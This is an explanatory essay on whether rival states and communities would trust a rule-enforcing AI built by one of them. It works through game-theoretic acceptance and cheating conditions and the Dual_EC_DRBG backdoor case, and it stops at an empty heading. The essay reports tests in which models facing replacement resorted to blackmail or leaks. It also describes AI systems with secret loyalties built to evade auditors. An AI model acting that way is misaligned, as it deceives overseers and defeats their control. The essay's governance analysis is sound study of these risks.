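# Why rivals would accept or refuse a rule-enforcing AI built by one of them

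## What a rule-enforcing AI is, and what outsiders must believe

A rule-enforcing AI, or enforcer, is a hypothetical machine with enough power to make states, firms or communities keep a small set of shared rules, while otherwise leaving them to live as they like. Writers on the long-term future propose it because people have long disagreed about how to live, will probably go on disagreeing, and have increasingly destructive weapons to use on each other. A world government that picked one way of life for everybody might stop the fighting, but it would also end the variety. An enforcer would let a monastery, a free port and a socialist republic exist side by side, and would step in only when one of them attacked another or prevented its members from leaving.

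Whoever builds the enforcer will almost certainly have rivals, who must then decide whether to accept enforcement by an AI that a competitor designed.

### Where the idea comes from

The most abstract version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world government would count, whether democratic or tyrannical, and so would a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. He liked singletons because they could end arms races and solve other problems that separate states cannot solve alone. But he also acknowledged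 that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people something better, as happens when an ordinary state goes bad.

The blogger Scott Alexander supplied the social half of the proposal in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In it, a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any like-minded group large enough to found a colony. Each colony lives by its own charter, however strict or strange. The wizard bans war between colonies and sets up a united government, UniGov, with an army whose only job at first is to crush invaders. Anyone who wants to leave a community can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy.

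Then the list of rules grows. UniGov stops pollution that harms other islands. It keeps one community's broadcasts away from another that does not want them, regulates child-rearing, sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities, and taxes people who leave a place after using its expensive schools. Each addition repairs a real defect, and most are hard to argue with, but within a few paragraphs the rules have expanded from "no attack, free exit" to include a school curriculum. Alexander also avoids the hardest part by stipulating that his wizard does not want to rule. He calls the islanders' affection for UniGov part of his fantasy. That is reasonable in a thought experiment about liberalism, but it means the essay has little to offer someone who distrusts the wizard.

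Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) describes a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would mainly hold back dangerous technology until humanity had worked out how to handle it. Its builders would program it with a strong inhibition against changing its own goals and a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The abstract of his later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a permanent nanny. Goertzel found it conceivable that the most powerful governments would cooperate to install a nanny, or that one party would install it "without asking everybody else's permission", but he discussed only the cooperative route further.

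Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that such an arrangement could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given human. An institution could then store its rules digitally, with error correction and copies all over the planet. It could also store minds that understand the purpose of the rules, and consult them when a new kind of case came up. AI systems would replace the human staff whose ambitions and deaths have brought down past regimes, and other AI systems would test them and reset them to a known state. With uncontested military and economic dominance, the institution could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a competitor from forming. The three argue only that this is feasible, and they are more confident about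 the storage than about an AI's goals staying the same. Even so, their argument means that outsiders who accept a bad enforcer cannot count on outliving it, as conquered peoples usually could.

### State A, state B and community C

Suppose state A leads the world in AI and announces that it will build an enforcer with two rules: no community may attack another, and anybody may leave their community. State B is A's rival, with a large army and an AI programme some way behind A's. C is a small religious community with no army or AI programme, and it mostly wants the other two to leave it alone.

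A is the builder. B and C are outsiders, since they would live under the enforcer without having built it. The specification is all the rules, goals and override rights that A gives the machine. It takes two forms, the text that A writes and the training that A uses to shape the machine's behaviour. A can publish the text, but the results of training are stored in billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. Specification time is the period before the enforcer takes up its role, when A can still set all of this. B and C care about this period because, if Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, they may not get another chance to object.

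### Applying rules, interpreting them and changing them

The more the enforcer gets to decide, the more B and C have to trust it. An enforcer that only applies rules needs rules that any onlooker could check, such as "no missile may cross a border". B could predict its behaviour from the text of the rules and compare its record with them afterwards.

Few of the things states and communities do to one another are so clear-cut. If A's hackers get into the control systems of B's power grid but switch nothing off, is that an attack? If an elder in C tells a young woman that her parents will never speak to her again if she leaves, is that coercion? The second question matters a great deal in Alexander's archipelago, where UniGov razes a city for "the slightest amount of coercion" against someone who wants to leave.

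An enforcer that settles such questions is interpreting the rules. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a fairly detailed scheme for keeping those interpretations from drifting. The institution keeps an original judge, an AI that has discussed many edge cases with the founders. For a hard case, it starts several fresh copies of that judge, gives each the evidence in a different order, and checks whether they agree. This is a good remedy for a judge whose views change over time, but it does not correct one that favoured A from the start. Every copy would have the same bias, so their agreement would not show that the judge was impartial.

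An enforcer that can amend its rules as well as interpret them could impose on C something that C never accepted, but one that can never change its rules keeps every drafting error for as long as it lasts. To address the second problem, Goertzel gave his AI nanny a mandate to stay open-minded about whether it was misreading its goals, though he admitted that it might misread that mandate too. He also wanted it to have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. That inhibition protects B somewhat if B is populous, but it hardly protects C at all.

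One compromise is to let certain named people amend the rules. Finnveden and his co-authors note that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of a particular group. If that group is A's cabinet, then by accepting the enforcer, B also accepts that A's cabinet can change the rules.

### Four things to believe

To accept the enforcer out of trust, and not merely because it has no choice, B must believe four separate things.

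First, outsiders must believe that the written rules are fair. B can at least read these, though it needs to read them carefully. A ban on attack freezes borders where they are when the enforcer starts work, so if A holds a disputed province that day, A keeps it. The two rules also leave A free to put pressure on B with an embargo. C will want to know at what age the right to leave begins, and whether an outsider may come into its schools to explain that right.

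Next, B must believe that the machine follows the written rules and no hidden ones. Even if the published rules are flawless, training could have given the enforcer a hidden loyalty to A. If it favored A only in close calls, each ruling would be defensible, and B might need decades of rulings to be sure of the pattern. B's belief would also be wrong if an honest mistake by A's engineers made the machine depart from the written rules.

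B also has to believe that nobody will alter the enforcer later. A's present leaders may be sincere, but if A's engineers keep the machine's files, run its data centres or hold an override key, a later government could change what was promised, and so could someone who stole the files or the key. Even maintenance meant to keep the enforcer stable creates this risk, because whoever resets the machine to a "known good" state chooses that state. B wants a machine that nobody can alter only if the first two beliefs are true, meaning that the rules are fair and the machine follows them, since otherwise such a machine is the worst thing B could agree to.

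Finally, B must believe that A has no second system that the rules do not constrain. A might keep a copy of the enforcer from before the training that installed the rules, or a military AI in another building that the enforcer has no authority over. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses a similar loophole in a more modest proposal, under which each state would deploy only AI agents that refuse to break a designated treaty. It considers whether the requirement should cover every agent a state deploys or only those used in certain domains, since a narrow scope leaves a loophole. The loophole is worse with an enforcer, because B might have disarmed in the belief that the enforcer would protect it, leaving A's second system unopposed.

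One false belief among the four is enough to ruin B, so B needs to be confident in all of them at once. If B were 90% sure of each and the four were independent, its confidence that all four are true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. They are probably not independent, since a builder willing to cheat on one is more likely to cheat on the others. That raises the joint figure, though never above 90%. It also means that much of B's doubt is about whether A would cheat, so evidence about A's intentions would change several of the four beliefs at once.

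C faces the same list but has fewer ways to check it. B has laboratories and spies, while C would have to rely on whatever A chose to show it or on the word of B, which has interests of its own.

### Why obedience does not help

Most research on making AI safe concerns alignment, which is whether an AI does what its builder wants. B is concerned with assurance, which is whether a distrustful outsider has strong enough evidence that the enforcer will treat it as promised. Progress on alignment partly provides assurance for the second of B's beliefs, because a machine that ignores its specification is no use to B however fair the specification is. But it can weaken assurance for B's other beliefs.

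If A solves alignment completely, so that the enforcer does exactly what A intends, B's safety depends on A's intentions. While A's control was shaky, B had some protection, because a plan to rig the enforcer might misfire and because A had its own reasons to fear the machine and test it hard. Perfect obedience removes both protections. Goertzel answered the fear that his AI nanny would turn tyrant by saying that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI has no reason to drop the goals its makers gave it. B could agree and still not be reassured, because A would have chosen those goals.

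*Treaty-Following AI* reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary AI agents in government service. It describes "loyal-but-lawless" agents, which would break their state's treaties whenever that served the state. Human officials sometimes refuse such work, leak it to the press, or worry about prosecution, and a loyal machine would do far less of this. The article cites experiments in which people asked others to cheat on their behalf, and machine agents complied much more often than human ones. Those experiments involved individuals delegating tasks, not governments, but B would fear the same pattern in a state's agents. Other states cannot tell a violation that the government ordered from one that its agent chose on its own, so they may assume the worst each time. A state that means to keep its word then has trouble proving it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which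 a party cannot make others believe a promise that it will later have both the power and the motive to break.

A disobedient enforcer is still unattractive. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making any very powerful AI friendly to humans. If they are right, A has to do nearly all the work of alignment before the question of B's trust arises.

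No enforcer of this kind exists, and current AI agents do not reliably follow even simple instructions. *Treaty-Following AI* reviews tests in which leading models that faced replacement or a change of goals resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often after being directly told not to.

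## When an outsider does better by accepting

State B will never be certain of all four beliefs. It may still do well to accept A's enforcer if it values peace highly and refusing would leave it worse off. The question of how certain it should be is much older than AI, because people have always had to decide whether to live under a power they could not control.

### Why people accept a ruler at all

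In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that agreements are worthless when nobody enforces them: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Everyone has a reason to break a promise when it pays and knows that others do too, so they all arm themselves and live in fear even when nobody is fighting. Forming small bands does not solve this, because a slightly larger band can still win. An alliance for a single war does not solve it either, because the allies fall out once the enemy is gone. Hobbes therefore wanted people to hand all their strength to one man or assembly, with enough force to frighten everyone into keeping the peace.

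State B could agree with all of this and still balk at A's enforcer, because in Hobbes's account the subjects make promises only to one another and the sovereign promises them nothing. If a subject accused the sovereign of breaking a promise and the sovereign denied it, no judge would stand above them both, and they would be back to fighting. Hobbes concluded that attaching conditions to sovereignty was pointless, but an outsider might conclude that it should keep its weapons. The outsider would also be worse off than Hobbes's subjects, who could at least go back to fighting, because a working enforcer would win any fight.

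### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

Hobbes did not explain exactly how the lack of an enforcer turns a dispute into a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) started from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree on the war's likely outcome without fighting. Suppose two parties must divide 100 dollars, and either can start a fight that costs each 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30. Rational states should nearly always be able to find such a deal.

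Rivals may miss a deal that both prefer to war because each has secrets about its strength and a reason to bluff. Fearon also identified a second cause, the commitment problem, which would remain even if neither side had secrets. He compares it to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a quiet life to an open gunfight. Both would gain from leaving each other alone, but neither can credibly promise to do so. Repeated encounters don't help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and can't retaliate later. An outsider that accepts a rigged enforcer is in much the same position as that gunslinger.

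The case closest to the enforcer is a state that is growing stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a simple model of this case, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose states A and B share resources worth 100 a year. Today each has an even chance of winning a war, which would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources. Next year A's enforcer will be ready, and A would be sure to win.

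If state B fights now, it expects half of the remaining 80, or 40 a year. If it waits, A will be able to take 80 a year by force, so B can count on only 20 a year. A's best peace offer is to hand over everything this year, which gives B 100 once and 20 a year after that. B therefore fights if it values next year more than three quarters as much as this year.

Both sides would have preferred a permanent even split, since 50 a year is better than 40. A would sign such a deal today, but next year it could get 80 by breaking it, and B knows that. Neither side has lied, made a mistake or misread the other's motives. As Fearon puts it, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion.

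Powell showed that the size and speed of the shift matter most. If a war destroys a fraction d of the resources and both sides care about the long run, state B fights when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the resources, and 50 points if it destroys a third. The rise in the example is exactly 50 points, so a war that destroyed more than a third would not be worth starting.

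There may be limits to what a nuclear-armed state B would accept. The model assumes that a war next year would still be costly for A, which is the only reason A leaves B its 20 a year. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a harsher case, in which rivals expect the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. A state with such a lead could win a war with almost no losses, so it would have no need to leave the loser anything. Patell and Guest warn that rivals might then be willing to risk even nuclear war.

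Historical cases support this only loosely. Fearon points to German leaders in 1914, who feared Russia's growing army and what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans to their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but everyone knew that nobody could enforce the promise. Fearon claims only that this fear may have made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself. He also cites the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for defending Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the islands to demand more.

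Concessions like those islands do not have to end in war. According to Powell, Fearon later proved that states bargaining over territory will avoid fighting if each piece handed over changes the military odds only a little. Fighting can break out when a single piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds a lot. Switching on an enforcer would change them about as much as any single step could.

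### The acceptance condition

We can calculate the highest risk an outsider should take. Let B be the outsider's gain if the enforcer is fair, and V_B its loss if the enforcer is rigged. (B alone is a number; the rival state is always "state B".) Let q be the outsider's probability that the enforcer is rigged, and U the value of its best alternative, which might be fighting, building its own enforcer, or carrying on as before. Values are measured relative to today's world, so a negative U means that refusing would leave the outsider worse off than it is now.

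On average, accepting is worth (1 − q)B − qV_B. The outsider does better by accepting when this is at least U, which rearranges to:

q ≤ (B − U)/(B + V_B)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose a fair enforcer would bring a gain of 10, a rigged one would bring a loss of 90, and refusing would change nothing, so U = 0. The threshold is then 10/100, or 10%. If refusing means an arms race that leaves the outsider at −10, the threshold rises to 20/100, or 20%. If U stays at −10 but the loss from a rigged enforcer is 990, perhaps because it could end the outsider's existence as a state, the threshold drops to 20/1000, or 2%.

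An outsider who is 90% sure of each of the four beliefs faces a risk of about 34%, which is too high in all three cases. To get the risk down to 10%, the outsider would need to be about 97.4% sure of each belief, and to get it down to 2%, about 99.5% sure.

Assurance lowers q but doesn't change the threshold. A can raise the threshold by making peace more valuable to the outsider or by reducing the loss V_B, for instance by giving the enforcer less power to do harm. When U is zero, doubling the gain and halving the loss each raise the threshold from 10% to 18%. When refusing would leave the outsider worse off, halving the loss raises the threshold more. At U = −10, it raises the threshold from 20% to 36%, while doubling the gain raises it to 27%.

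A can also raise the threshold by lowering U, the value of refusing, without improving the enforcer. An embargo or threat that makes refusal worse by 10 raises the threshold by ten points when V_B is 90. When V_B is 990, it raises the threshold by only one point, so threats do little to win over an outsider that has a great deal to lose. An outsider whose alternative is better than a fair enforcer should always refuse, and one whose alternative is worse than a rigged enforcer should accept even if it knows the enforcer is rigged.

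U can also be low when nobody makes threats. Powell notes that the cost of staying armed forever to deter attacks may exceed the expected cost of one war to remove the danger. He gives this as a reason states fight, but it is an equally good reason to accept an enforcer, which would make much of that spending unnecessary.

In these terms, a shift in power is a fall in U. State B can fight or build today, but it may be able to do neither once A's lead has grown. A could therefore win B's acceptance just by waiting, without any better evidence. Because B can foresee this, it has the strongest reason to act while its alternative is still good.

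That reason is stronger the more certain state B is of the fall. Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt, namely that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, and that the leader would use it to destroy its rivals. If state B gave each an even chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, it would put the danger at one in eight. Patell and Guest infer that fairly modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. But the same doubts make acceptance less likely, because an outsider that thinks A may never manage to build an enforcer has a decent alternative in waiting, and so might neither attack nor sign.

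### Four kinds of outsider

Outsiders differ widely in what they could lose and what alternatives they have, so the same enforcer, backed by the same evidence, might be acceptable to one and unacceptable to another. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern.

| Outsider | B | V_B | U | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed rival | 10 | 990 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Middle power | 10 | 190 | −10 | 10% |
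| Firm protected by courts | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25% |
| Small community with no alternative | 10 | 90 | −80 | 90% |

State B's nuclear weapons already protect it from conquest, so it would gain relatively little from an enforcer and lose an enormous amount if it disarmed under a rigged one. It could also build or fight instead. To accept, it would have to be 99.5% sure the enforcer wasn't rigged. If A's lead grew until B's alternative was worth −40, B would need to be only 95% sure.

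A middle power could neither beat A nor build an enforcer soon, and how it would fare if it refused depends mostly on what other countries do. Hobbes says that a person who votes against the sovereign the majority has chosen must submit or stay in the condition of war, where anybody may destroy him without injustice. Similarly, each neighbour that joined A's enforcer would leave a middle power more isolated outside it. A would have good reason to sign up the easiest countries first, and middle powers to agree that none of them will join until A meets their terms.

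A company that must let a competitor's AI settle disputes on a shared trading platform can limit its losses if the AI is rigged, because it can sue, leave the platform and perhaps recover its money. The courts are the judge that Hobbes said was missing between sovereign and subject. The company can therefore accept a one-in-four chance that the AI is rigged, but it could not if the AI also had power over the courts.

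That leaves C. If larger neighbours are likely to overrun it, nearly any enforcer is an improvement.

### Consent and submission

If the threshold is 90%, C should accept an enforcer even if it thinks the enforcer is probably rigged. Suppose C puts the risk at 60%. Accepting is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 90 = −50, while refusing is worth −80. C therefore accepts, even though it expects to be worse off than it is today and A has given it no assurance.

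Hobbes would not have objected to accepting a rival's rule out of fear. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, he says that people who choose a sovereign differ from people who yield to a conqueror only in that the first group fears one another and the second fears the conqueror. Since both act out of fear, he thinks that anyone who calls the bargain with the conqueror void would have to call the other one void too.

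He has a point, because hardly anybody would accept an enforcer without fearing something. But he leaves out a useful test, which is whether the outsider would still accept if it had a tolerable alternative. If U is zero, C's threshold falls to 10%, far below the 60% risk it sees, so C would refuse. Its acceptance is therefore submission. An outsider that put the risk at 5% would still accept, so its acceptance would be consent. C's acceptance is submission whether it fears A or state B, although A caused the fear only in the first case.

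The difference matters to A as well as to C. An outsider that has submitted will want to leave as soon as its alternatives improve, so it has a motive to hide weapons and help anyone planning to sabotage the enforcer. Others also learn little from its signature. If state B sees fifty small communities join, it may learn how frightened they were but not whether the enforcer is fair.

### What a threshold leaves out

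The calculation assumes that every outcome has a finite value. Many members of C would say that no amount of peace could make up for losing their faith, which amounts to an infinite V_B and a threshold of zero. By this calculation, C would refuse if there were any chance of rigging. But a neighbour's army might destroy the faith too, so if nothing else matters to C, it should accept the enforcer if that makes losing the faith less likely.

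Fearon doubts claims that something cannot be divided or traded, because states can usually pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia dons have apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that even when the prize cannot be divided, there are deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, and that the real difficulty is making either side keep to them. This argument fits a border dispute better than it fits C's faith, which C is unlikely to let a lottery decide.

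An outsider may also object to the rules themselves. Calling B a gain assumes that a fair enforcer is good for the outsider, but an honest enforcer that froze A's hold on a disputed province might be bad for the outsider. If B is lower than U, evidence about the machine won't help, and A has to change the rules. Both sides are also guessing at q, because nobody has a record from which to estimate how often builders rig enforcers. A cautious government might act on the highest figure it finds plausible.

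The people who decide for an outsider may have different interests from the rest of its population. Powell models a state with two factions, one of them in power. The ruling faction may choose war if winning would improve its chances of staying in office, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle. An enforcer could create a similar conflict. If free exit would let half the population leave, state B's rulers might refuse an enforcer that most of its people would welcome. They might also accept a rigged one that promised to keep them in power.

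### A specification nobody would fight over

State B's trouble comes largely from the importance of who builds the enforcer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposes a way to make this matter less. The paper concerns a superintelligent AI that could reshape the world, which is a larger job than enforcing two rules, but it raises the same question of who writes the AI's goals. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished to be, and to act where those wishes agree. The programmers would not write down their own moral principles, and their wishes would count for no more than anyone else's.

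Yudkowsky called this starting procedure the "initial dynamic", since the AI could replace it if that was what people would want. One heading in the essay is "Avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamics". If A's machine would consult the people of B and C on the same terms as A's own, state B would lose little if A finished first. B's best alternative to accepting, building its own machine, would lead to the same outcome after an expensive race.

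He also had an answer for someone he calls Dennis, who thinks it fair that Dennis should own the world. If you are selfish but do not know whom the programmers would favour, the best rule you can urge on them is to ignore all such claims, including Dennis's and your own.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Bill Hibbard objected that the proposal discounts the politics of AI design. I think the proposal itself partly supports his objection.

 

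Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers choose the starting point, and that different starting definitions of what people "would want" might lead to different final ones. The machine's builder therefore still decides whose wishes count and how to idealise them. C has particular reason to worry about this, because a secular programmer might think that a believer who "knew more" would no longer believe, and the machine could then end C's way of life in the name of C's own wishes.

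State B could accept an imperfect procedure if the alternative were a war. It would still have to believe that A had installed the procedure A had published, and A could easily install a different one.

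## Why the builder is tempted to cheat while writing the rules

State A will probably never have a better chance to cheat than while it is writing the enforcer's rules. Changing the rules or the training takes almost no effort then, and few people would see it happen, while the benefit could last as long as the enforcer does. State B will also soon lose its power to punish A, because a working enforcer would stop B from attacking.

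### The repeated-game test

States keep many agreements that no court enforces, largely because they expect to deal with each other again. A country that breaks a trade deal may face tariffs for the next twenty years. Game theorists call this a repeated game, and they have a simple test for whether cheating is worthwhile.

Let V_D be the builder's gain from a rigged enforcer, over and above what a fair one would give it. Let d be the chance that others detect the rigging (not war damage, as in Powell's formula), and s the cost they can then impose on the builder in each period. Finally, let δ be the weight the builder gives to next period compared with this one. Punishment that starts next period and never stops costs the builder sδ + sδ² + sδ³ and so on, which adds up to sδ/(1 − δ). The builder suffers this only if someone detects the rigging, so cheating pays if:

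V_D > d·s·δ/(1 − δ)

Suppose a period is a year, δ = 0.9, s = 5 and V_D = 30. Under endless punishment, the builder loses 5 × 9 = 45. If detection is certain, it would lose 45 to gain 30, so it stays honest. If the chance of detection is one half, the expected loss is only 22.5, so it cheats. The builder breaks even when the chance of detection is 30/45, or two thirds. A less patient builder is harder to deter. At δ = 0.8 it would lose only 20, so it would cheat even if it were sure to be caught.

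State B has detected cheating only if it is sure enough to act on what it has found. It must usually persuade other countries to act too, since one country's sanctions seldom hurt much.

### When nobody can punish

The test assumes that the punishment can go on forever. That is reasonable for trade deals but not for a machine built to stop states from coercing each other. Suppose state B discovers the rigging one year before the enforcer takes up its role. B can punish A only for that year, and A loses 4.5. With three years' warning, A loses about 12. Even if detection were certain, B would need eleven years' warning to outweigh A's gain of 30.

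Once a rigged enforcer is running, s is zero, so the right-hand side of the test is zero too, however patient the builder is and however obvious the rigging. Any gain then makes cheating worthwhile. Cheating here brings a lasting gain and a short punishment, whereas in most repeated games the gain is quick and the punishment lasts many years. At δ = 0.9, an advantage of only 3.3 a year is worth the full 30 if it lasts forever.

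State B could punish A more severely than with sanctions while it still had the power. If B would respond to rigging with a war that left A 40 worse off, certain detection would deter A again. But B would have to detect the rigging before the enforcer started work and made any rulings, so it would have to rely on inspecting the machine and how A made it.

A weak enforcer might leave B some way to punish A. If it only shot down missiles, B could still refuse to trade with A, and s would be smaller but not zero. But A also specifies what the enforcer stops, and if A planned to cheat, it could define an embargo as an attack.

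### Forms of cheating

The most open way to cheat is to write rules that favour the builder. Suppose the ban on attack covers troops, ships and missiles but not computer intrusions. It applies to everybody equally, but if state B's strength is its army and A's is its hackers, only B loses its main weapon. B can see this and refuse to sign, so such rules are closer to hard bargaining than to fraud, unless A hides the advantage in definitions that C has no lawyers to study.

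An override key is harder to judge because A would have a legitimate reason to keep one. If nobody can guarantee how the enforcer will behave, a prudent builder will want a way to stop it. But A could also use the key to switch the enforcer off while A's army crossed B's border. Telling B that a key exists helps little unless B also knows who holds it and what it does.

A could also make the first enforcer fair but keep control over amendments and successors. Hardware wears out and designs improve, so somebody will eventually train a replacement, which begins a new specification time. By then the first enforcer will have ended state B's power to punish, so nothing would deter A from cheating. B would learn nothing about the replacement from testing the first enforcer, however thoroughly it did so.

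Finally, A could publish fair rules, give up its key, and train the enforcer to favour it anyway.

### Hidden loyalty as a governance problem

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines this danger inside a single country. It distinguishes AI systems that openly obey a leader from systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, like a human spy. A secretly loyal system would use its own judgement about how best to help the person it really served, rather than misbehaving only when it saw a particular password.

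An open loyalty shows up in documents, so voters, courts and customers can object to it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, concedes that governance and public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties, but argues that they can't be relied on for secret ones, which are designed to escape that oversight. In terms of the test, a secret loyalty gives the builder most of the V_D of an open one at a much lower d.

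So far researchers have shown only a narrow version of secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, describes an experiment in which researchers trained openly available models to favour a particular party under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them apart from ordinary ones. Whether anyone can yet build a broad version, which decides for itself when and how to help, is an open question. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for it, but thought that models might acquire these soon.

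Davidson and his co-authors expect detection methods to improve too, so they do not claim that the cheat must win. They worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the builder, or may lack access to the training data and the model's internals. State B would have both problems if A were well ahead and guarded its secrets, and C would be even worse off.

A builder could also claim that any cheating was an accident. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behavior and said it was unintended, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* attributes it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. That may well be the full explanation. But outsiders cannot tell whether a builder ordered such behavior, so state B would struggle to persuade other countries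 to impose sanctions over what might be a bug.

### Cheating by a faction

People on the builder's side may have different interests. A's president might promise a fair enforcer in good faith while a minister, a security agency or the head of the laboratory arranged for an unfair one. Davidson and colleagues think that executives at the leading AI project are the most likely culprits, although they also consider government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. An executive who had replaced most human developers with AI might need to make only one generation of internal systems loyal to that executive. Those systems could then make the next generation loyal too, and so on until a loyal system was deployed in the military.

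A faction may also be harder to deter than a country. Suppose a minister has an 80% chance of staying in office each year and does not care what happens to A afterwards. The minister's weight on next year is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and endless sanctions on the country are a loss of only about 13 to the minister, who would therefore cheat for a gain of 30 even if detection were certain. Fear of prison could still deter the minister, but only until the minister controlled an enforcer that could overrule the police.

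State B might even be the one to rig the AI. Banerjee and Aarne include nation-states among those who might secretly tamper with another country's AI, and B's spies would have an obvious motive. A's leaders therefore have their own reasons to want an AI that somebody can check, since a hidden loyalty could deceive them too.

### The case of Dual_EC_DRBG

In one well-documented case, a government agency appears to have rigged a technical standard that much of the world relied on, though nobody has rigged a rule-enforcing AI. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) is the most detailed study of the case.

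Encryption needs random numbers, and computers make most of theirs by using a formula to stretch a little real randomness into a long stream. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the secret keys. In June 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a standard containing four such formulas. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. The two authors named on the standard worked for NIST.

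The formula uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody can feasibly find the number from the result. The generator holds a secret number m. At each step it outputs most of the digits of mQ and turns mP into its next secret. An onlooker cannot work out mP from mQ.

Now suppose that whoever chose the constants knows a number k such that P = kQ. That person can take an output and multiply it by k:

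k × mQ = m × kQ = mP

Someone who knows the number k that links the constants P and Q can use it to compute the generator's next secret from an output, and then predict everything that follows. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, but that leaves at most 65,536 possibilities to try. Anyone can make a pair of constants with a known k by choosing k first and computing P from Q, and nobody else can tell from P and Q whether someone did.

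John Kelsey, one of the two NIST authors, asked in October 2004 where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop that July, replied that Q was in essence the public half of a key whose private half was random. He wrote that a public rule could have generated Q instead, but "NSA kyboshed this idea", and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said ten years later that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

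In 2005 Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, reported the possible trapdoor to the American standards body that was working on a parallel standard. The NSA answered that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. NIST then added an appendix on how users could make their own constants, but advised them not to, and under another rule, anyone who did so could not get certification. NIST later wrote that the appendix had "initially mitigated" the weakness, which is hard to accept given that rule.

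Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the trapdoor publicly in August 2007. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. A revision that March had already made the trapdoor easier to use. In the 2006 version, mixing extra input into each request often blocked the attack, but the 2007 version added a step that let the attack work again. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's secret, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done this better.

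On 5 September 2013, the *New York Times*, *ProPublica* and the *Guardian* published reports based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to the *New York Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The Benton Institute's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* reports that, according to one document, the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products.

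Within days of the September reports, NIST advised against using the algorithm. On 21 April 2014, it announced that it had removed the algorithm from the draft revision, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). The withdrawal is usually dated to this announcement, though the final revision came out only in June 2015.

The case against the NSA is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published k. Richard George, a former NSA official, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the algorithm for its own use and was happy for others to pick different constants. That is hard to reconcile with the certification rule. He also said that nobody had shown the attack working in real life, but Bernstein and his co-authors had just helped to test it by putting constants with a known k into several widely used products. Wherever the algorithm was actually in use,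 they could break connections in between a few seconds and about three hours.

### What the delay was worth

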